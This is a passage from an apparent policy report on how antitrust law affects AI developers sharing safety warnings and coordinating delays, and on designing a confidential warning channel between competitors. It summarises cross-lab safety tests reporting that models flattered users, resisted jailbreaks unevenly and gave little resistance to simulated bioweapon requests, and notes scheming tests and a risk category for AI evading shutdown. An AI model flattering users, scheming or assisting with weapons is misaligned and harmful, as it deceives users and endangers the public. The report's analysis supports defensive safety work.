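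Companies have a better chance of defending an agreement under antitrust law if they can show that it helps competition. A shared test for jailbreaks, for example, lets customers compare models, but it is harder to argue that a pause helps customers choose.

Judges have reason to be suspicious when competitors talk about safety. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit, who argued that plastic conduit was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to vote at a meeting of a fire-safety association. The association then kept plastic conduit out of its model electrical code by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give one of the steel makers antitrust immunity.

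### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

Companies had similar worries about cybersecurity in 2014. That April, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, found that some companies hesitated to share information on computer threats because their lawyers had warned them about it. The agencies said in a joint statement that antitrust should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that details of a threat are usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

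The statement could not stop a customer or a state from suing, so some uncertainty remained. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law.

Lawyers disagree about how far the act covers AI. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that safety research falls within it, while Just Security concludes that it does not cover the present risks. Coverage depends largely on the finding being shared. An attempt to steal model parameters is an ordinary cyber threat, but a model's ability to help with biological weapons is not. The act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, and it does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or plans for future competition.

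The act is also repeatedly at risk of expiring. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, and Congress then extended it until December 11, 2026 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). On December 8 the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the act again but fund the government only until March 19 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

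Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate next year, so a longer renewal may become easier. Until then, developers that rely on the act should check that it is in force on the day they share anything.

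### The guidelines withdrawn in 2024

In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had explained how officials would analyse a joint project and described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. These zones never covered conduct that is illegal in itself, so the withdrawal matters more for joint research than for an agreement to delay.

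Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. Felstead saw his vote as a sign that the FTC might write new guidelines. More recently, Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

The agencies have asked the public for comments on a replacement. They had issued no guidance on AI security by early August 2026, according to Just Security. Experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey were still asking for guidance in mid-November, so the agencies had probably not issued any by then either. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One wanted the Justice Department to respond promptly to requests for "business review letters," in which the department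 tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described.

### What S. 5105 would protect

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, or S. 5105. Their main stated motive is to stop Chinese developers from copying American models, but the bill covers much more than that. It lists six risks:

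- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
- AI makes it substantially harder for the people responsible for a system to monitor it, restrict it or switch it off.
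- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms.
- An AI system is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

A model's ability to find weaknesses in encryption would probably count as help with a cyber weapon. Ordinary fraud, discrimination and harm to children are not on the list, so warnings about them would get no new protection.

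Under the bill, two or more companies could exchange information about a covered risk in good faith. They could also lend each other software, hardware, data or staff. Dealing with the risk must be their "exclusive purpose", which the bill defines to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of what they do is for anything else. A company that receives information must use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses, so its security team would have to keep a competitor's warning away from the sales staff.

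The bill would also let competitors agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models. Before they start, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that names the risk and describes the restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no limit on how long the restriction can last. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn why a product was late.

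If someone sued, the companies would have to prove it was more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and only for the purpose the bill allows. The bill would give them a defence in court, but customers could still sue, and a company could spend years and a lot of money before it won.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not protect companies from an injunction if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies proved their good intentions. The covered risks include China's development of dangerous AI, so the government could argue that an American delay makes the United States less safe.

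Representative Bob Latta proposed an earlier version in June (the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). It would have required notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC, and either agency could have removed the exemption on its own finding that the companies were acting in bad faith. Under S. 5105, a court decides that question, which gives developers more certainty.

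The sponsors' summaries are a poor guide to the bill's provisions on delay. Neither the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) nor the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* mentions that competitors could agree to hold back models. Banks' office also presents the bans on price-fixing and boycotts as applying to the whole bill, but the bill's text applies them only to the exchange of information and assistance. An agreement on prices would still not qualify as a delay.

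The bill is not law. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action beyond the bill's introduction in the Senate. In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, but negotiations continued afterwards. If Congress does not pass S. 5105 before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

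### Three cases

Suppose a developer catches a group using false accounts to copy its model, and sends two competitors a list of the accounts and their network addresses. Sending the list is probably legal today if it leaves out what the customers paid and each competitor decides for itself whether to close an account. S. 5105 would make the legality clearer.

If the three companies agreed to refuse to serve everyone on the list, they would be organising a boycott, which the bill's protection for exchanges does not cover. They could try to rely on the bill's protection for joint limits on the use of AI, but they would have to notify the Justice Department first. Sharing the evidence and deciding separately would be simpler, and would give an innocent customer on the list a better chance of finding a company that will correct the mistake.

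A joint delay is harder to defend. Suppose three companies find that their next models can help people make biological weapons, and agree to hold the models back for 60 days while they improve safeguards. At present they risk lawsuits and possibly criminal charges. Under S. 5105 they could go ahead after giving notice, as long as safety was the real purpose. If one of them also wanted the 60 days to finish a late product, an email about that from its sales team could defeat the defence. The Justice Department could also point out that 60 days is about two thirds of the 93-day Chinese lag that Raschka measured in December.

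A request from an official would not make an agreement to delay legal. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support prices and later said that federal officials had known of and approved the programme. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval gave them no immunity. The companies that the NSA reportedly asked to pause their work on encryption could each agree to the request separately, but they should not promise one another to keep waiting.

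An agreement between competitors on prices is illegal now and would stay illegal under S. 5105, even if three developers agreed to add the same small surcharge to pay for safety testing. The bill also would not protect exchanges of cost information, so a developer that describes a new safeguard to a competitor should leave out what it costs to run.

### The calls for a coordinated slowdown

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building new ones. The letter mentions "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

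Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the idea in an essay on September 12, calling on the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei wrote that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption before beginning.

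Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the executives agreed to slow progress below the pace competition would have produced, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

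To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies committed to a common plan and did not merely share an opinion. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that they had no such plan yet. Altman's statement about not waiting is more useful to the subscribers, although each company could on its own do the work Altman described. The employees' letter is weak evidence, because competitors have a constitutional right to petition the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

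Executives should still be careful with public appeals. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a public call with investors to propose ending a price war, even though its competitor had not accepted. Valassis had named specific prices. The closest equivalent in AI would be a chief executive who offers to delay a named model by 60 days if a competitor does the same.

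In November, Amodei published a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It calls for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Antitrust law would hardly matter under this plan, because a company that obeys a statute has not made an agreement with its competitors.

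### Objections from rivalry with China

Huamani reports that President Trump rejected the September calls and that the administration wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. The waiting period in Amodei's plan could give a Chinese developer that did not wait time to catch up. For example, if a developer built a new generation every 180 days and stopped all work for 75 days before starting the next, it would complete about three generations in two years instead of four.

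In practice the loss would be smaller, since a company can do other work while it waits. The loss also depends on whether the companies delay release or training. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, a slower public release holds them back too. Just Security argues that American companies could rebuild some of their lead by jointly limiting early access to trusted partners. Delaying training does not have this advantage, because it slows the American companies' own progress while competitors keep working with the models already on sale.

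Other critics think the companies want protection from competition. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

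It is reasonable to suspect that the companies are asking for regulation out of self-interest. If every American developer waits the same number of days, the leading company keeps its lead, and in late November that company was Anthropic. Large companies can also afford assessments and outside testers more easily than small ones. But parts of the plan would be unpleasant for Anthropic, such as having evaluators in its offices and officials who could block its training. Trump has also said that the regulation the companies want could bankrupt them, which would make self-interest an unlikely motive.

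### Whether antitrust law is the main obstacle

The best evidence that antitrust law prevents useful contact is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to conversations about detecting when someone copies a model, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Most members should want these conversations, since they all lose from copying. A Just Security article adds that in-house lawyers can take so long to review a contact that busy researchers give up. People who helped develop the idea behind S. 5105 wrote the article, so it is not neutral, but the lawsuit in September showed that the fear of being sued is realistic.

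Even so, companies have cooperated under current law. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. They used only publicly released models, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared attention from regulators. They also issued a joint statement on encryption in December 2026. No antitrust rule prevented OpenAI from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra on its own.

Competition alone could explain much of the silence. The firms in Gordon and colleagues' model choose not to share even though they face no legal risk. Companies can also use legal advice as a convenient reason not to help a competitor. In a statement published by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that with the bill in place, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

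Companies that want to cooperate also have other legal routes, though none is ideal. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

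| Route | A warning to competitors | A joint delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 cybersecurity act | Yes, if it concerns a cyber threat | No | May expire on December 11 |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Yes, within a formal joint project | No, it excludes limits on output | Too slow and formal for an urgent warning |
| Business review letter | Yes | Only if the Justice Department has no objection | Often takes months and does not stop private lawsuits |
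| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Yes, within the agreement | Possibly | The government must sponsor it |
| S. 5105 | Yes, for the six risks | Yes, after notice | Not yet law |

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint delay, and only Congress or the executive branch can remove it. Rivalry with China makes both less likely to do so. But the law is a poor reason to withhold a plain technical warning. A manager can ask the company's lawyers which sentence in the draft creates the antitrust risk. The company can then delete that sentence, such as one giving a release date, and send the rest. If the lawyers can't identify one, the company is probably staying silent for commercial reasons.

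## Building a channel between competitors that does not leak

Once its lawyers have cleared a warning, a developer has to get it to the right people at competing companies and keep it away from criminals, foreign intelligence services and the competitors' sales staff. The largest American developers already have a channel for this at the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Banks and airlines have run similar exchanges for decades, and AI developers can borrow many of their rules.

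### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Building a trusted channel was part of the Frontier Model Forum's job from its launch in July 2023, but its members signed an agreement only in March 2025, after lawyers and technical staff had spent about a year deciding what it should cover. In the meantime, the forum helped Anthropic and OpenAI notify researchers at other members about jailbreaks and threats that the two companies were publishing, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

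Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, but only with one another. The Forum lists nine permitted uses for what they receive. Most are plainly defensive, such as detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A member may also use a warning in "safety-specific" model development, for example to create training data that closes a known safety gap. This use is harder to police because the engineers who do this work may also work on making the model more capable.

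In June 2026 the forum still had the same six members, which did not include SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, or any Chinese developer. The forum could therefore warn six companies about a jailbreak that works on every leading model while the other developers remained unaware of it.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a researcher or an attacker. In May, the forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

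Neither account includes how many warnings members sent, how quickly they arrived or which flaws anyone fixed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, shows no later update on the subject except testimony to Congress in June. A confidential channel can't publish its jailbreaks, but a yearly count of warnings would reveal little. Outsiders know that members use the channel, but not whether it carries one warning a year or one a day.

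In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) see gaps in the forum's membership, its depth on security and its routines for sharing information during an emergency. The industry leaders, officials and other experts they consulted ranked improving information sharing as the second most important of the AI security projects they considered.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

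Competitors can also exchange risk information by testing each other's products. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models that the other had already released. Each company relaxed some external filters on its models that would have interfered with the tests. They published the results on August 27.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both, like OpenAI's o3, were very good at keeping a secret password from a user who tried to extract it, with perfect scores on one set of tests. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best on tests for scheming.

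Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own models. But The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 put up little resistance to simulated requests for help with terrorist attacks and biological weapons. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree (Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

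These results are more useful for finding flaws than for ranking companies. OpenAI tested Claude with some prompts that people had originally used to attack OpenAI's own models, and Claude may have different weak points that nobody tested. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes, and after OpenAI accounted for them in one jailbreak scenario, Claude did about as well as o3. Anthropic admitted that its setup may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in tasks with external tools.

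A company that tests a competitor's model can find problems the competitor didn't think to look for. OpenAI valued Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" because they went beyond its own usual priorities. Cross-testing also limits leaks, since the tester can share its findings with the model's owner alone.

Mutual testing between competitors is too slow for an urgent warning. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published their results, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, a successor to the models Anthropic had tested. Mutual testing also depends on continued access. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude that summer, saying that OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow safety tests. Companies that plan to test each other regularly should put that exception in writing before they have a commercial dispute.

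### Direct contact or an intermediary

A developer that finds a flaw in one competitor's model should usually tell that competitor directly, because this is fast and nobody else needs to know. Direct contact becomes impractical when a flaw affects many companies. Six companies need 15 separate relationships to reach one another, and 30 companies need 435, each with its own contacts and secure line. With an intermediary, 30 companies need only 30 relationships.

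An intermediary can also hide the sender's name. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) does this for banks. Under its *Operating Rules*, staff or software confirm that a report comes from a member, pick out the technical clues and check them against other sources. FS-ISAC then sends an alert that names the sender only if the sender agrees.

Recipients have less reason to believe an anonymous warning, a problem raised by people at a workshop on new sharing organisations (ISAO Standards Organization's *Breakout Session The What* (2016)). An intermediary that knows the sender can solve much of this problem by vouching for the report. But anonymity is weak in a group as small as the FMF. A recipient knows that the warning came from one of five other companies, and the style of the tests may well reveal which. Developers should write each warning assuming that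 competitors will guess who sent it.

Aviation shows why the choice of intermediary matters. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots and air traffic controllers to report their mistakes and near misses, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over their licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within 10 days, but accidents and crimes are not protected.

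AI developers need an intermediary that neither competes with nor punishes them. This could be a problem for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

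The planned standards authority for frontier AI follows the model of FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said what enforcement powers it would have. If it can discipline members, voluntary warnings should go to another organisation, or at least to separate staff who don't pass them on to its enforcement team.

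Others want a new exchange for AI, modelled on FS-ISAC. Gekker and colleagues think a dedicated organisation would work far better than separate projects. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes one that would include developers, data centre operators and national security agencies. It points out that the exchange in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would serve industries that use AI, such as power and water, but not the companies that build it.

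*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) advised Congress to strengthen existing channels because that would be faster than creating new ones. Meserole runs one of those channels and so has an interest in the advice, but the argument is sound for urgent warnings about AI models, because adding SpaceXAI to a working agreement should take less time than founding an institution. A new exchange makes more sense for data centre operators, which the forum does not serve.

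### How the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Let p be the chance that any one recipient leaks a warning and n the number of recipients. If they leak independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Recipients (n) | Chance that each one leaks (p) | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 5.9% |
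| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 30 | 1% | 26.0% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 5.8% |

A company that counts competitors instead of the people who read a warning can badly underestimate the risk of a leak. If six companies each let five people read it, there are 30 recipients, and the chance of a leak is about 26% rather than 6%. Choosing more careful recipients also reduces the risk. In the last row, 30 people who are each one-fifth as likely to leak are about as safe as six ordinary recipients.

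The formula leaves out any weakness that all the recipients share. Suppose they all read warnings on one platform, and there is a 2% chance that someone breaks into it. With six recipients, the total risk rises from 5.9% to 7.7%, and reducing the number of recipients cannot bring it below 2%. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend treating the exchange as a high-value target. The exchange should also delete exact attack methods once members have fixed the flaw, so that a later intruder finds less to steal.

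### Choosing the people who receive warnings

A company should name each recipient, because no one can tell how many people can read a warning sent to a shared mailbox. At FS-ISAC, a main contact at each bank decides who gets an account for the alert system. Users can't share accounts, and the contact must report immediately when a user leaves the bank.

Other exchanges choose recipients by their jobs. The telecommunications group ETIS admits only people whose jobs are relevant to the subject, and its guidelines warn that a leak can make members less willing to share. Under a US programme for sharing information about cyber threats with defence contractors, each company typically named 3 to 10 people and told the government their citizenship and security clearances, according to an unofficial copy of the rules in the *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*.

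Each AI developer probably needs about three to five people in the channel. These include someone who understands the model's safeguards, someone from security, and a deputy for each so that someone is available when a jailbreak is found at a weekend. Counsel may have to check export limits before a foreign national sees controlled details.

The sender can also word the warning slightly differently for each company. If the text later appears online, the wording shows whose copy it was. Recipients who know this have another reason to be careful. The sender must keep the technical instructions the same in every copy.

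### How much to reveal

A warning can contain up to four levels of detail. The table uses an invented example, a jailbreak that relies on long role-playing conversations.

| Level | What the sender reveals | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The problem exists | Long role-play can weaken safeguards against requests about weapons | Every developer |
| How to detect it | Harmless test conversations with the same structure, and the failure rate to expect | People who test models |
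| How to fix it | The filter or training change that worked, and how well | People who build safeguards |
| How to reproduce it | The exact prompts that produced dangerous answers | A few people who have to confirm that the fix works |

The levels can overlap. A fix may show an attacker where the flaw was, as in the experiment where GLM-5.3 worked backwards from Firefox's security fixes. A good test may contain most of the jailbreak. Before sending anything, the developer should ask a colleague who doesn't know the method how much of it they can reconstruct from the draft.

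The British government's *Cyber threat intelligence information sharing guide* distinguishes an outside attacker's methods from "indicators" such as network addresses and email addresses. Indicators are safer to share and quick to use, but an attacker can change an address in minutes. A description of the method stays useful for longer, but a thief would learn more from it.

### What staged disclosure saves, and what it costs

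In staged disclosure, the sender starts with a general warning and a test, and gives the dangerous details only to companies whose models fail it. Suppose again that six companies have named five people each. A leak of the exact prompts would do 40 units of harm, on the decision rule's illustrative scale, while a leak of the general warning and the test would do 4.

If the sender gives everything to all 30 people at once, the expected loss is 0.26 × 40 = 10.4. If it first sends them only the warning and the test, and two companies' models fail, it then sends the prompts to three people at each of those companies. The expected loss is 0.26 × 4 for the warning plus 0.059 × 40 for the prompts, or 3.4 in total, so staging reduces the expected loss by 7.

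The drawback is that if the test and the request for details take two days, both companies begin their repairs two days late. This hardly matters if nobody else knows about the flaw. But if criminals are already using it and do 5 units of damage a day, the delay adds 10 units, and the sender should have released the prompts at once. At that rate, staging is worthwhile only if it delays repairs by less than about 34 hours.

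Members can shorten the delay by deciding in advance who may release the details and to whom, so that an answer comes within an hour or two of a failed test. The sender also shouldn't wait to understand the cause before sending the general warning. Gekker and colleagues advise exchanges to put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness.

Staging also creates a commercial risk for the recipient, because a company that asks for the prompts reveals to a competitor that its model has the flaw. An intermediary can hold the prompts and handle the requests so the sender never learns who asked.

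### Handling labels

Recipients need to know with whom they may share a warning. Most cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines the labels as follows.

| Label | Who may see the information | A suitable AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | Exact prompts for a dangerous jailbreak |
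| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Tests and fixes for that jailbreak |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | Signs of an attack on customers' accounts |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | A general description of a new type of attack |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to the public |

Plain AMBER lets a recipient share information with its clients, meaning the people and organisations that receive cybersecurity services from it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell such services, so a jailbreak warning labelled AMBER could spread well beyond the six members of the FMF. To keep the warning inside those companies, the sender has to label it AMBER+STRICT.

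FS-ISAC treats any unmarked report as AMBER, so a sender in a hurry doesn't accidentally release it to everyone. Members must continue to obey the labels after they leave. An AI exchange should copy both rules but make AMBER+STRICT its default.

The labels control who sees a warning but don't cover what a recipient may do with it, how to encrypt it or whether a company's own AI assistants may index it. The sender can add restrictions, which recipients have to follow. A sensible one would be "Do not enter into any AI system outside the safety team". The labels are not legal classifications, and FIRST does not intend them to affect freedom-of-information laws.

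### Keeping warnings away from product teams

Even a careful warning about a capability of concern can show a competitor's product team what to try. CI-ISAC, the Australian exchange for critical infrastructure, forbids members to take "any competitive advantage" against one another from what they learn there (*Operating Rules v6.0*, 2026). The FMF's list of permitted uses serves a similar purpose. Both rules are hard to enforce because the sender can't see what happens inside another company.

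Companies discussing a merger use a "clean team", a few people who may see the other side's secrets and who stay out of pricing and product decisions. At an AI developer, the clean team would receive the warning, run the test and tell the model's engineers what to change, but not necessarily why. It would log who read each warning. Anyone who left the team for a product group would lose access at once and avoid closely related work for a few months.

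The separation can't be complete. Some flaws are so deep in a model that only the people who trained it can fix them, and they may need to see the jailbreak. In that case, the clean team should give a named engineer only the information needed for the repair and record what it shared.

Dated records protect the recipient too. Under FS-ISAC's rules, information is not confidential if the recipient already had it or developed it independently. A company that was already working on the same discovery needs notes that predate the warning, or the sender may accuse it of copying. For the same reason, a developer may prefer to receive only a general description until it has checked its own research.

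### Comparing data without handing it over

Two developers may suspect that the same group is attacking both of them but be unwilling to exchange customer lists. They can compare hashes instead. A hash function turns a piece of data, such as an email address, into a short string of characters. The same address always gives the same string, and nobody can run the function backwards. If the same string appears on both companies' lists, they have that address in common.

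Hashing protects data only if others can't guess it. The older and still common type of internet address has about 4.3 billion possible values, and one graphics card can hash them all within seconds, so a company that receives hashed addresses could recover them all. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents outsiders from doing this, but not other members who have the key.

A better method is private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure in which each company learns which entries the two lists share and nothing about the rest. A dishonest participant could still fill its list with millions of guesses, so members should limit the length of the lists and how often anyone can compare them.

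Ordinary hashes also stop matching after any change, so a jailbreak with one extra comma has a completely different hash. For images and videos, companies use hashes that stay similar after small edits. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed in 2016 to share such hashes of terrorist material. Matching jailbreaks is much harder because an attacker can rewrite the whole text and keep the trick, so developers will usually have to share a description or a test instead.

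Airlines compare how often something goes wrong by sending flight data to MITRE, a neutral non-profit research organisation, under a US programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. Each airline can compare its own record with the industry's but can't see a competitor's. AI developers could do the same with the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. The group must not be too small, because if only two companies take part, each can work out the other's figure from the average. Gekker and colleagues still list privacy-preserving methods for sharing AI incidents as work to be done, so developers probably can't buy a finished system yet.

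### Passing information to the government

Companies will be less candid if they think a regulator is listening. FS-ISAC keeps financial regulators out of its members' channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their own agency's systems. It gives a member's information to the government only with that member's explicit permission, and it doesn't name the source. Information flows more freely in the other direction, through FS-ISAC staff who work with American and British cybersecurity agencies and bring official warnings back to the banks. Central banks and regulators have a separate forum, where they too can submit reports anonymously (FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules*).

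The Frontier Model Forum is exploring how to share information with government partners. It should adopt the permission rule, with two exceptions written into the agreement. Members must remain free to make any report the law requires. The forum should also be able to alert the authorities if a warning shows an immediate danger to life and it can't reach the sender.

Members should also agree on how to handle subpoenas. Under FS-ISAC's rules, whoever receives one tries to notify the exchange before handing anything over, so that the affected companies can ask a court to limit the disclosure. Journalists or competitors may also use freedom-of-information law to request material that members voluntarily give an agency. Meserole has asked the government to explain when it would have to release such material. Until it does, a sender should ask the agency about this before submitting anything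 and put the most sensitive details in a separate document.

### Admitting small and foreign-owned companies

A small company's model can have the same flaw as a large one's, and criminals will use whichever model is left unfixed. The Frontier Model Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

Each new recipient adds a little risk of a leak. If six recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking, adding a seventh like them raises the chance of at least one leak from 5.9% to 6.8%. If a leak would do 40 units of harm, the seventh company adds 0.4 units of expected harm, so the group should admit it if warning it would prevent more harm than that. A start-up with poor security and a 5% chance of leaking would add 1.9 units. It may still deserve a general warning and a test, which would do much less harm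 if leaked.

Banks have solved this problem with different levels of access. At FS-ISAC, American community banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only alerts critical to the whole sector, without access to the members' platforms. FS-ISAC can also limit an alert to a region or a group with a common interest. A similar arrangement would let a small AI developer receive urgent tests and fixes without access to every competitor's secrets.

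Before sharing warnings with a foreign-owned developer, the exchange should check who controls the company, where its staff will read the warnings and whether a government could force it to hand them over. It may also need an export licence to share some details. A British or Canadian developer with good security may still be a safer recipient than a careless American one. FS-ISAC operates in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific, so a multinational exchange is feasible. Including Chinese developers would be much harder, because China's government has broad powers to demand information from Chinese companies.

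A member of any size may take warnings and never send one. To prevent this, Gekker and colleagues suggest membership fees, expected contributions and benefits that depend on reporting. FS-ISAC considers how actively people share when it chooses members of its regional threat committees. AI developers could similarly reserve early access to non-urgent research for companies that contribute. They should not punish a company that doesn't contribute by withholding an urgent warning, since its users would suffer.

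### How each design typically fails

Leaks attract the most attention, but a channel can also fail because warnings arrive late or nobody acts on them. A person running the exchange could notice the signs below without reading any company's private files.

| Design | Typical failure | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | It depends on personal friendships and stops when someone changes jobs | Some companies hear of the same flaw days after others |
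| Intermediary | Reports wait for review, or one break-in exposes them all | The time from report to alert keeps growing; old attack methods are still on the system |
| Named recipients | The list is out of date, or nobody is on duty | Former employees have working accounts; weekend alerts stay unopened until Monday |
| Staged disclosure | Companies wait too long for details they need | Members discover the method themselves before the sender releases it |
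| Handling labels | Senders choose the strictest label out of habit | Recipients constantly ask for permission to show a warning to the engineer who has to fix the flaw |
| Clean team | The warning stays with the team and never reaches the model | The company has opened the warning, but its released model still fails the test weeks later |
| Hashed data | Small changes prevent matches | Companies describe the same attacker but their lists never match |
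| Permission before telling the government | Members use the rule to keep serious dangers from officials | Requests for permission go unanswered, and agencies first hear of flaws from the press |
| Limited membership | Outsiders remain exposed | Criminals exploit flaws in other companies' models that members fixed months ago |
| Access for small companies | Some join only to collect information | A company downloads everything and contributes nothing |

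## Acting together against copying by foreign developers

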